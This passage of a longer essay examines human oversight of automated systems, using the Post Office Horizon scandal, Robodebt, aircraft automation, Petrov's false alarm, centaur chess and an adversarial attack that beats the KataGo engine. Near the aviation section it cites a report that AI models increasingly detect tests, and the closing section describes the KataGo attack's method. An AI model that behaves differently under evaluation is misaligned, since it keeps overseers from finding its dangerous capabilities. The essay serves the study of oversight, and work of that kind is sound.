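A 2010 note that staff from both companies discussed at a meeting shows that they understood this. It concerned a bug then affecting about 40 branches, none of which had been told. The note set out three solutions, each with a drawback. Fujitsu could alter the branches' figures, but that might raise questions about tampering. It could correct the errors through the usual accounting process, but then branches might learn that Horizon could lose data. Or it could leave the branch data as it was and write off the loss, although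 some subpostmasters might be owed money. The note also listed the risks of the bug becoming widely known, including that it could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies".

When a case became criminal, the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. English law lets private bodies bring prosecutions, so no independent prosecutor had to look at the evidence before the Post Office charged someone. It often charged people with both theft and false accounting. Williams explains that most defence barristers would have advised that a theft conviction probably meant prison, while pleading guilty to false accounting probably didn't. An innocent person who had signed false accounts to keep her branch open therefore had a strong reason to accept such a plea deal.

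Prosecutors in England must give the defence any material that might help it. In the case of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster whom the Post Office successfully prosecuted in 2010, its staff objected to a request for Horizon data because of what Fujitsu would charge. A disclosure officer also classified an article about Horizon's reliability as sensitive, on the ground that the defence could use it to blame the system. (Misra's side had supplied the article in the first place.)

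In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office accountant, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He argued, in part, that the Post Office's record of successful prosecutions supported the view that subpostmasters were guilty. But those prosecutions had relied on Horizon's figures, so the convictions could not show that the figures were right. Ismay also considered an independent review, which became riskier for the Post Office as it convicted more people. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose the review in court. If the Post Office seemed to doubt its own system, he wrote, all its prosecutions would have to stop, and the Court of Appeal might ask about the people already in prison.

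Some of the Post Office's paid advisers did object. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm that worked on its prosecutions, advised that a Fujitsu engineer had given statements vouching for Horizon without mentioning at least two bugs he knew about. Clarke recommended a weekly call to gather reports of faults in one place. Within weeks he heard that someone had ordered staff to destroy the minutes of one of these calls. He warned in writing that a decision to do this could amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice. The Court of Appeal commended him, but his advice stayed confidential until November 2020.

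In 2012 the Post Office had also appointed an outside firm, Second Sight, to investigate. The firm concluded that Horizon could in some circumstances be flawed from a user's point of view, and that the Post Office had not always supported its subpostmasters properly. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that in 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight and ended a scheme for mediating disputes. Computer Weekly had been reporting on Horizon since 2009, and around the same time the Post Office's top lawyer sent the magazine a letter that it considered threatening.

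With only the courts left, about 555 people joined a lawsuit led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates. The Post Office countersued, with claims that included fraud, and according to Computer Weekly it spent more than £100 million of taxpayers' money fighting subpostmasters. Midway through the trial about Horizon, it asked the judge, Fraser, to step down. He refused, but the request delayed the computer experts' evidence by weeks.

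His judgment, in December 2019, found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its replacement still had many bugs, especially up to 2015. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The claimants had won, but they had already agreed to settle for £57.75 million. After paying their lawyers and the investors who funded the case, they had about £12 million left to share, or little more than £20,000 each.

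### The presumption that computers work

The law made a subpostmaster's position worse because courts in England and Wales presume that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The presumption developed in cases about devices such as traffic lights, and for most everyday machines it saves time at little risk.

For some years the law was stricter about computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer record as evidence only if the party relying on it could show that there was no reasonable ground for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the record. A signed certificate from someone responsible for the computer was often enough to show this.

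In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It thought the test was becoming impractical for large, complicated systems, and it relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from mistakes in the data people enter. Parliament agreed, and from April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon, the ordinary presumption applied to computers too.

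Horizon's bugs were often neither obvious nor the user's fault. The 2010 note warned that a branch could appear to have balanced when it had made a loss or a gain. A defendant could in principle overturn the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu held the evidence, and a subpostmaster who asked for it without knowing what it contained could seem to be looking for an excuse. Cornerstone Barristers' *Court of Appeal Overturns 39 Convictions* reports that the court concluded the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by assuming people were guilty unless they could show otherwise.

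Keeping section 69 may not have saved them. Fujitsu's engineer was willing to state that he fully believed Horizon recorded data accurately, so the Post Office could probably have obtained a certificate too. The law already required the Post Office to disclose known bugs, and it failed to do so. A more useful reform might require prosecutors to hand over a system's error records before the defendant has to show that anything is wrong. The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists have proposed a similar rule.

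In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on changing the presumption. One difficulty is deciding which records a new rule should cover, since criminal courts handle so many text messages and photographs that few people want an expert to confirm that each one is reliable. The call for evidence closed that April, and the presumption remained in force while ministers considered the replies.

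### What finally reversed the decisions

The 2019 judgment overturned no convictions, but the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, used the judgment's findings to send 42 cases to the Court of Appeal. By then the Post Office conceded that 39 of the 42 people had not had a fair trial. The court also held that prosecuting those 39 at all had been an affront to its conscience. It dismissed the other three appeals because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon.

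At that pace, the remaining appeals would have taken many years. In January 2024 a television drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, made the scandal a national political issue, although the main facts had been public since 2019. In May, Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds of convictions at once. The act did not cover subpostmasters prosecuted by the benefits department, so they still depend on individual reviews.

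Who was to blame is still partly unsettled. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has already found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could produce false losses. But the volume it published in July 2025 is mostly about the victims and their compensation. The inquiry plans to publish the remaining volumes together, and had not done so by mid-November 2026. It must first give everyone it criticises a chance to respond. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reports that the police are waiting for the final volumes before they recommend any charges. The police have also warned that there may be no prosecutions for another five years unless they get money for nearly twice as many investigators.

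Australia's Robodebt scheme produced false debts by a much simpler method. From 2015 the government took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and was unemployed in the second would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to have hidden income while on benefits. Recipients then had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the law. When tribunals set aside some of the debts, the government didn't appeal, so it avoided a binding ruling from a higher court and continued the scheme. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was invalid.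 The following year it promised to refund about A$720 million. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel".

In both countries, people outside the institution had to take it to a court that it could not overrule. Robodebt lasted about four years, while the subpostmasters waited nearly 20 for Fraser's judgment. One likely reason is that anyone with a payslip and a calculator could see what was wrong with averaging, and a lawyer could argue, without looking at any software, that it was illegal. Horizon's victims needed records that their opponents controlled. People challenging a decision by a modern AI system may be in the same position or a worse one, because even its developers often cannot trace why it gave a particular answer.

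### What Horizon does not show about capable machines

Horizon did a clerk's arithmetic, sometimes incorrectly, and could not exercise judgment, plan or argue for itself. The case shows that people can trust a machine far more than its capability warrants when a respected institution vouches for it, but it does not show people deferring to a superior machine. In Bostrom's story, people dismiss the objectors because the AI has a good record, whereas Horizon's record was bad and the Post Office hid the worst of it.

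Not everyone who defended Horizon trusted it. Jurors who believed its figures, and some auditors, may have shown automation bias, but internal documents show that some Post Office staff believed as early as November 2000 that Horizon was causing losses. A manager who knows about a bug and keeps quiet is protecting the institution, as managers have also done with faulty products that contain no computer. The Post Office had a national network that ran on Horizon, a reputation as a trusted brand and, later, a growing number of past convictions to defend. The people who knew most about the bugs worked for the Post Office or Fujitsu, just as the people best placed to raise the alarm about an AI system often work for the company that makes it.

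A more reliable system would have accused fewer innocent people, but each of them might have been less likely to be believed. Suppose software errors cause 300 of every 1,000 shortfalls. An investigator then has good reason to check when someone blames the computer. If errors cause only 3 in 1,000, and guilty people also blame the computer, that explanation is nearly always false, and a busy investigator will reasonably stop listening to it. Nobody will then believe the three innocent people unless someone checks the log anyway.

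## Aircraft automation: who has the final say when seconds count

The Post Office wrongly trusted a computer over the people who disputed its figures. Aviation authorities have also given a machine priority over people, but only in one narrow situation, where this has probably saved lives. With other aircraft systems, pilots kept the authority to overrule the machine but lacked the practice, information or time to use that authority well. Accident investigators have reconstructed some of these failures second by second.

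### Two instructions at Überlingen

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic controllers. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. From several replies, TCAS works out how far away another aircraft is and how fast the gap is closing. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest. For two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, that is 10/900 of an hour, or 40 seconds.

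*Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the thresholds above 20,000 feet. When the estimate falls below 48 seconds, a voice in the cockpit calls "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but do not yet manoeuvre. At 35 seconds TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and the pilots should start to comply within five seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends. According to an FAA presentation, when either direction would give enough separation, TCAS picks the one that keeps the aircraft from crossing each other's altitude.

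On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague had gone to rest, a habit managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual alert that should have warned the controller of the conflict. He was also busy with a late arrival at a second workstation. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him, but couldn't get through.

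BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

| Seconds before the collision | In the Tupolev | In the Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the crew starts to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend", and the captain complies |
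| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

A copilot sitting behind the Tupolev's pilots, with no official duties on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who knew nothing about either aircraft's advisory, then made matters worse by telling them that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

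The instructor had some reason to follow the controller rather than TCAS. International rules at the time left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The controller, who evidently knew about the other aircraft, had also just given him a clear order. BFU thinks the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

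The controller's order might have worked. The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their original altitude, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed safely beneath it. But the crews needed to follow the same plan, and the Tupolev's crew did not take into account that TCAS had almost certainly given the Boeing the opposite instruction. In medicine, the reason to obey a formula is that it may predict better than a doctor, and overruling it for one patient does not make it wrong for others. Pilots have a different reason to obey TCAS, because overruling it can make the other pilot's correct response fatal.

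In January 2001 a controller in Japan mixed up two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its TCAS advised a climb, but the crew followed the controller while the other aircraft descended on its own TCAS advice. The 747 avoided a collision by diving at the last moment, which seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators recommended that pilots always comply with TCAS, but their report came out a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

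In October 2002 BFU urged the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to require pilots to follow an advisory even if a controller contradicted it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but argued that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". ICAO's council adopted stronger rules in March 2003, which took effect that November. In 2008 engineers published a new version of TCAS that is better at reversing its advice when one crew goes the wrong way. At Überlingen the two aircraft had stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude during the descent, too close for the old version to order a reversal.

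### Safer without the override

The EUROCONTROL newsletter *ACAS Safety Letter* (2002) reports that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of 25 when both crews follow its advice. Mid-air collisions between airliners are too rare to confirm this by counting them, so the figure is best read as an estimate.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) checked radar recordings from central European airspace and found that pilots often did not fly collision-avoidance advisories correctly. In one analysis of 1,184 events over 12 months, crews responded correctly to only 38% of the advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Incorrect responses include climbing too slowly as well as flying in the wrong direction. EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management agency, and IATA, the airlines' association, surveyed 3,800 pilots and found that they had not followed 15% of advisories and that 6% of responses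 were in the opposite direction.

Pilots who didn't follow the advice most often said they could see the other aircraft. This resembles Meehl's broken leg, because the pilot seems to know something decisive. But at night or in busy airspace she may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and she cannot see what the other crew's computer has told them to do. According to *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, Airbus's A380 and A350 can fly the advisory automatically, partly because the company worried that pilots would react slowly or wrongly.

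This is hard to reconcile with a common principle for controlling AI. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that in high-risk uses AI should only support people, who must make the final decision. Few decisions are riskier than which way to steer two airliners, so on this view the Tupolev's instructor rightly had the final say, and the current rule is wrong to give it to the automated system.

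People still control TCAS, even though pilots gave up an override. Engineers choose its thresholds, regulators approve changes, and investigators examine what it did. They have months or years for decisions that a pilot would have to make in five seconds. Misplaced trust in a single advisory also usually does little harm. The FAA case study cites a typical altitude change of 300 to 500 feet, after which the crew returns to its old course.

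### When the autopilot lets go

TCAS tells pilots exactly what to do, so they don't have to work out the whole situation first. When an autopilot disconnects, pilots have to take control without being told what to do.

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. A few minutes after the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

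According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the aircraft was flying normally when the autopilot disconnected. The crew could have kept the aircraft's attitude and engine power steady until the airspeed readings recovered, which took about a minute. Instead the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet, slowed down and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The pilot kept pulling the nose up for most of the descent, which made recovery impossible. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

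The stall warning was correct, so in one sense the crew failed by ignoring a machine. But its design was confusing. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the sensor readings and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly but briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake.

Long-haul pilots usually fly by hand for only a few minutes around takeoff and landing. The BEA found that neither copilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and kept control, so the handover alone did not cause the crash. But a safe handover depended on a skill that the crew had almost no chance to practise in their ordinary work.

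### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mostly with industrial plants in mind. Designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable. But they leave the operator the tasks they didn't know how to automate, as well as the job of monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. The failures are likely to be unusual, so the operator needs more skill than an ordinary operator but gets less practice because of the automation.

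Bainbridge thought that operators who seldom control a process by hand become clumsier at it. They also find it harder to recall what they know, because people retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often. When they take over, they need time to find out what state the process is in, and an emergency may not allow it. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have this experience.

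Monitoring doesn't keep operators ready either. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Designers can add an alarm, but somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Like Wiener, Bainbridge saw that an operator cannot check a faster machine's decisions as they happen and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

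A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an autopilot hands back control on one flight in 100, and a pilot who flies 300 times a year takes over three times a year. With that much practice, she loses control in one takeover out of 1,000. Engineers then make the autopilot 100 times more reliable. The pilot now takes over about once in 33 years, and because she is out of practice she loses control in one takeover out of 20:

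| | Practised pilot, older autopilot | Unpractised pilot, better autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 1 flight in 100 | 1 flight in 10,000 |
| Loss of control per takeover | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Loss of control per flight | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The autopilot has become 100 times more reliable, but flying is only twice as safe. If the unpractised pilot lost control one time in five when taking over, flying would be more dangerous with the better autopilot than with the old one.

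Bainbridge suggested letting operators of automated systems control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, where that is impractical, practise in a simulator. Simulators help less with failures that nobody has foreseen, although they can teach general ways of handling them. She also pointed out that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training. That could weaken a business case that relies on savings on skilled staff.

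*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways in which human oversight of AI can reduce harm. People can take over when the system fails, detect its errors while it is running, or work with it so well that together they do better than either alone. Air France 447 was a failure at the least demanding of the three, even though an alarm alerted the crew that the autopilot had stopped.

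### MCAS and the switch

On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots had to counteract software that most had never heard of. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like the older models, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down, for up to about nine seconds at a time.

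A pilot could counter MCAS's nose-down push with electric switches on the control wheel. Five seconds after he released them, MCAS could act again if the sensor reading was still too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

This happened to Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, soon after it left Jakarta. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor was giving readings about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft. Helped by luck and an extra pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the motor that moves the tail surface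 and landed safely.

Boeing had obtained the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. According to a 2020 report by the majority staff of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, Boeing was under commercial pressure to let airlines move pilots from older 737s to the 737 MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required such training.

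Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser, in which the tail motor moves when it shouldn't, and would follow the existing checklist by turning off two cutout switches. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed they would respond to the unexpected movement within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. A real fault was also harder to recognise than the checklist implied, because MCAS stopped and restarted while the bad sensor set off several other warnings.

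After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the checklist. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. This crew did turn off the switches, roughly half a minute after MCAS first acted. That stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the electric switches on the control wheels, so the pilots could move the tail surface only by turning a separate wheel by hand. With the engines still at takeoff power, the aircraft was going so fast that the force of the air made this wheel extremely hard to turn. The crew apparently restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

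American investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the pilots, who could have reduced engine power. The objection was fair, since a slower aircraft would have been easier to control. But Boeing had treated the switches as a sufficient safeguard for ordinary crews, and they were not enough for this crew, which found and used them within a minute. The pilots' position was close to what Gaube and colleagues warn about, oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

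Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. The FAA allowed it to fly again after 20 months, with several changes. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree by more than a small amount. It acts only once each time the sensors indicate a high nose, and its strength is limited so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Pilots now learn about MCAS and practise in a simulator.

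Regulators strengthened pilots' override of MCAS after weakening their override of TCAS. The two decisions are compatible. A TCAS advisory depends on another aircraft's path and an agreement between two computers, and the pilot can't check either in time. MCAS was acting on one sensor, and pilots who could see the ground getting closer had better information than that sensor provided.

### Petrov's false alarm

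On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Relations between the two countries were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov had reason to distrust the system but little direct evidence that it was wrong. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

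Petrov later gave several reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed an attack, although it might not yet have been able to. He also admitted that he had not been certain. Most of the details come from his own interviews. He had no authority to launch missiles, and it is unclear what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

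His suspicion was also statistically sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and that the satellites gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Only about one alarm in 100 would then be real, even if the system never missed an attack. A warning of something extremely rare is often false unless the detector is extraordinarily reliable. This is usually much less of a problem for TCAS, because it responds to an aircraft that really is nearby.

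The consequences of a mistake were also different. A pilot who obeys an unnecessary TCAS advisory changes altitude for a minute or so. Soviet leaders who acted on a false missile warning could have started a nuclear war. If the attack had been real, Petrov's report might have left them several fewer minutes to respond. Given what he knew, he was right to ignore the machine. But his success is poor evidence that an officer with a veto will generally make the right choice, since people would have heard much less about him if he had passed on the warning and a general had dismissed it.

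### Why aviation could correct its machines

TCAS and MCAS each have a narrow task that engineers can describe precisely. TCAS, for example, cannot reroute a flight. Both also deal with well-understood physics, so engineers can calculate what should happen when two aircraft converge or a tail surface moves by a given amount. This does not guarantee a good design, as MCAS's reliance on a single sensor showed, but it let investigators identify the fault and test a correction without having to infer the system's goals.

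A regulator must also certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. Officials can refuse, or withdraw permission later, as they did with the 737 MAX. But this safeguard depends on the people doing the review. The FAA had delegated much of the work on the MAX to Boeing employees, and the House committee found that the agency had not fully understood MCAS when it approved the aircraft.

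AI developers face weaker requirements and a harder testing problem than makers of aircraft systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most measures for managing the risks of advanced AI remain voluntary, and AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. A collision-avoidance computer may fail in a situation its testers left out, but it does not behave better because it is being tested.

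When certification fails, public investigation can still stop the same accident from happening again. German law required the BFU, the national air accident investigator, to look for ways to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Fire and impact destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer in the Überlingen collision, but investigators recovered data about both aircraft from a damaged memory chip in the Tupolev's. They published the mistakes made by the controller and the crew, along with the contradictions in the official rules. The Post Office, by contrast, was prosecuting people and rarely asked for Fujitsu's logs.

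Investigators can learn a great deal from airline flights because millions of broadly similar ones take place each year. Most TCAS advisories end safely, so researchers can study pilots' responses without waiting for a collision. But regulators have to act on what investigators learn. The near miss in Japan revealed the danger of conflicting instructions 17 months before the Überlingen collision, and investigators had linked MCAS to the Lion Air crash well before the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed.

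## Chess and Go engines: what people add once the machine is much stronger

Pilots can still do some things better than their automation. Chess players have far fewer such strengths, because the best chess programs, called engines, would beat the world champion in nearly every game. Yet nobody has lost control of anything to a chess engine, and the reason is not that engines are good at only one thing.

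### How long people could still help

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. People and machines remained closely matched for several years. In October 2002 Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz. He won two games by playing quietly for advantages too many moves ahead for the program to calculate.

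Eight large "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 let players consult any program during the game. A person and an engine playing together became known as a centaur. Kasparov, quoted in *AI in Chess* (2026), concluded from the 2005 results that a weak player who worked well with a machine could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player who worked badly with a machine.

The people in these teams seldom had better ideas than the engine. *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post by the economist Tyler Cowen on the blog Marginal Revolution, describes how they ran several programs, noticed where the programs disagreed, and had them analyse those moves more deeply. They also stopped an engine from wasting time on an obvious recapture and prepared traps in openings that the opposing program was known to play. Much of this depended on engines having recognisable faults, such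 as a poor grasp of blocked pawns.

The teams' advantage over engines playing alone is less certain in size than people usually assume. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later engine to grade 850 freestyle performances and about as many by engines alone. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later engine's choice of move, but they did slightly worse than the engines on average error size. That may be partly because the engines' best results came from matches with more thinking time. Neither measure counts how often a team beat an engine.

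By Cowen's account, the best teams of people and engines were still stronger than engines alone in 2008, at 90 minutes a game. By 2013, some experienced players doubted that a person added anything at that speed, though they thought people still helped with a day for each move. In games of a minute or less, people had by then been useless for some time. In *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), Cowen writes that engines had for years been too strong for such teams to make sense. He adds that choosing between engines had become useful again because the newer ones work on different principles, but that a program now makes the choice.

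People kept adding to engine play longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may legally use engines. Jon Edwards, an American correspondence player, describes the end of that period in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a move he had prepared before the game. The move seemed at first to lose a piece, and engines did not confirm that it worked until he made them search deeper. A few years later he won the 32nd world championship with two wins and 14 draws, but neither win owed much to the quality of his play. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one opponent apparently entered the wrong move and another seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Setting those cases aside, the other 120 games in the final produced one decisive result. A commenter in the Lichess forum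 thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no wins in the next final.

So people now add very little, but all these draws don't prove that they add nothing. Experts have long believed that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If so, two nearly faultless teams will draw even if one has a more useful human. A better test would pit an engine alone against the same engine with a person helping it. Correspondence tournaments don't provide this test because every player is a person with an engine. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* argues, with low confidence, that people still help by choosing which openings to analyse. Edwards sees some hope in very slow manoeuvring. In one game of the final he spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance a single pawn. He then gave up the plan because the next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn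 move, and a player can claim a draw after 50.

### What an 800-point gap means

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points below another's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A player 400 points behind expects 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09. At 800 points the result is 1 ÷ (1 + 10²) = 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01, so in 100 games the weaker player might manage two draws and lose the other 98.

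*AI in Chess*, a page on a personal website, puts the gap between the best engine and the best human at 820 Elo points. The figure is rough because engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines. Researchers have also used Elo gaps to measure how well a weak overseer can check a stronger system.

### Human–AI teams outside chess

Few jobs have ratings like those in chess, but many experiments have compared people, AI and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 of these experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better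 (g = −0.23).

People helped when they were better than the AI to begin with. In those cases the team beat both of its members, with g = 0.46 against the better one. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one study in the review show the difference:

| Share correct | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
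| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when to overrule an AI that is better at it. The same was true of the clinicians who overrode statistical rules and made their predictions worse. The freestyle players, similarly, helped while they could still see what was wrong with an engine.

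The average loss also appears in mostly newer research on generative AI, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it disappeared when the 2024 review counted only experiments from 2022 and 2023. The review team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers. It finds that teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.35. Dropping the outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

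AI agents did most of the work for the update, including the search and the extraction of numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, compared with 451 that tested people with and without it, so most of this research cannot show whether people helped the AI or got in its way. In the update, teams also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead to follow up because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

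Even so, a hospital or a bank should not necessarily remove people wherever the AI scores higher. An average gives little weight to a rare disaster, and a person who slightly lowers accuracy every day may be worth having if she prevents one. She can do that only if a much stronger machine still makes mistakes that a person would notice, as Go engines do.

### The ring that KataGo could not see

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

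Their program lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changes that estimate only a move before it loses the ring. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, already enough to outplay the best humans, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

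The attacking program scores 97.3% against KataGo, but it is bad at Go, and ordinary amateurs beat it. Elo ratings describe this poorly because they give each player a single number. Under the Elo formula, that score implies the program is about 620 points stronger than KataGo, so no amateur should have a chance against it.

People can also carry out the attack themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the research and a strong amateur player, studied the program's games, then won 14 of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

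Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Years of successful play had not exposed it because ordinary opponents had no reason to steer the game towards such strange positions. This is another case where a clean record was misleading, although here no deception was involved.

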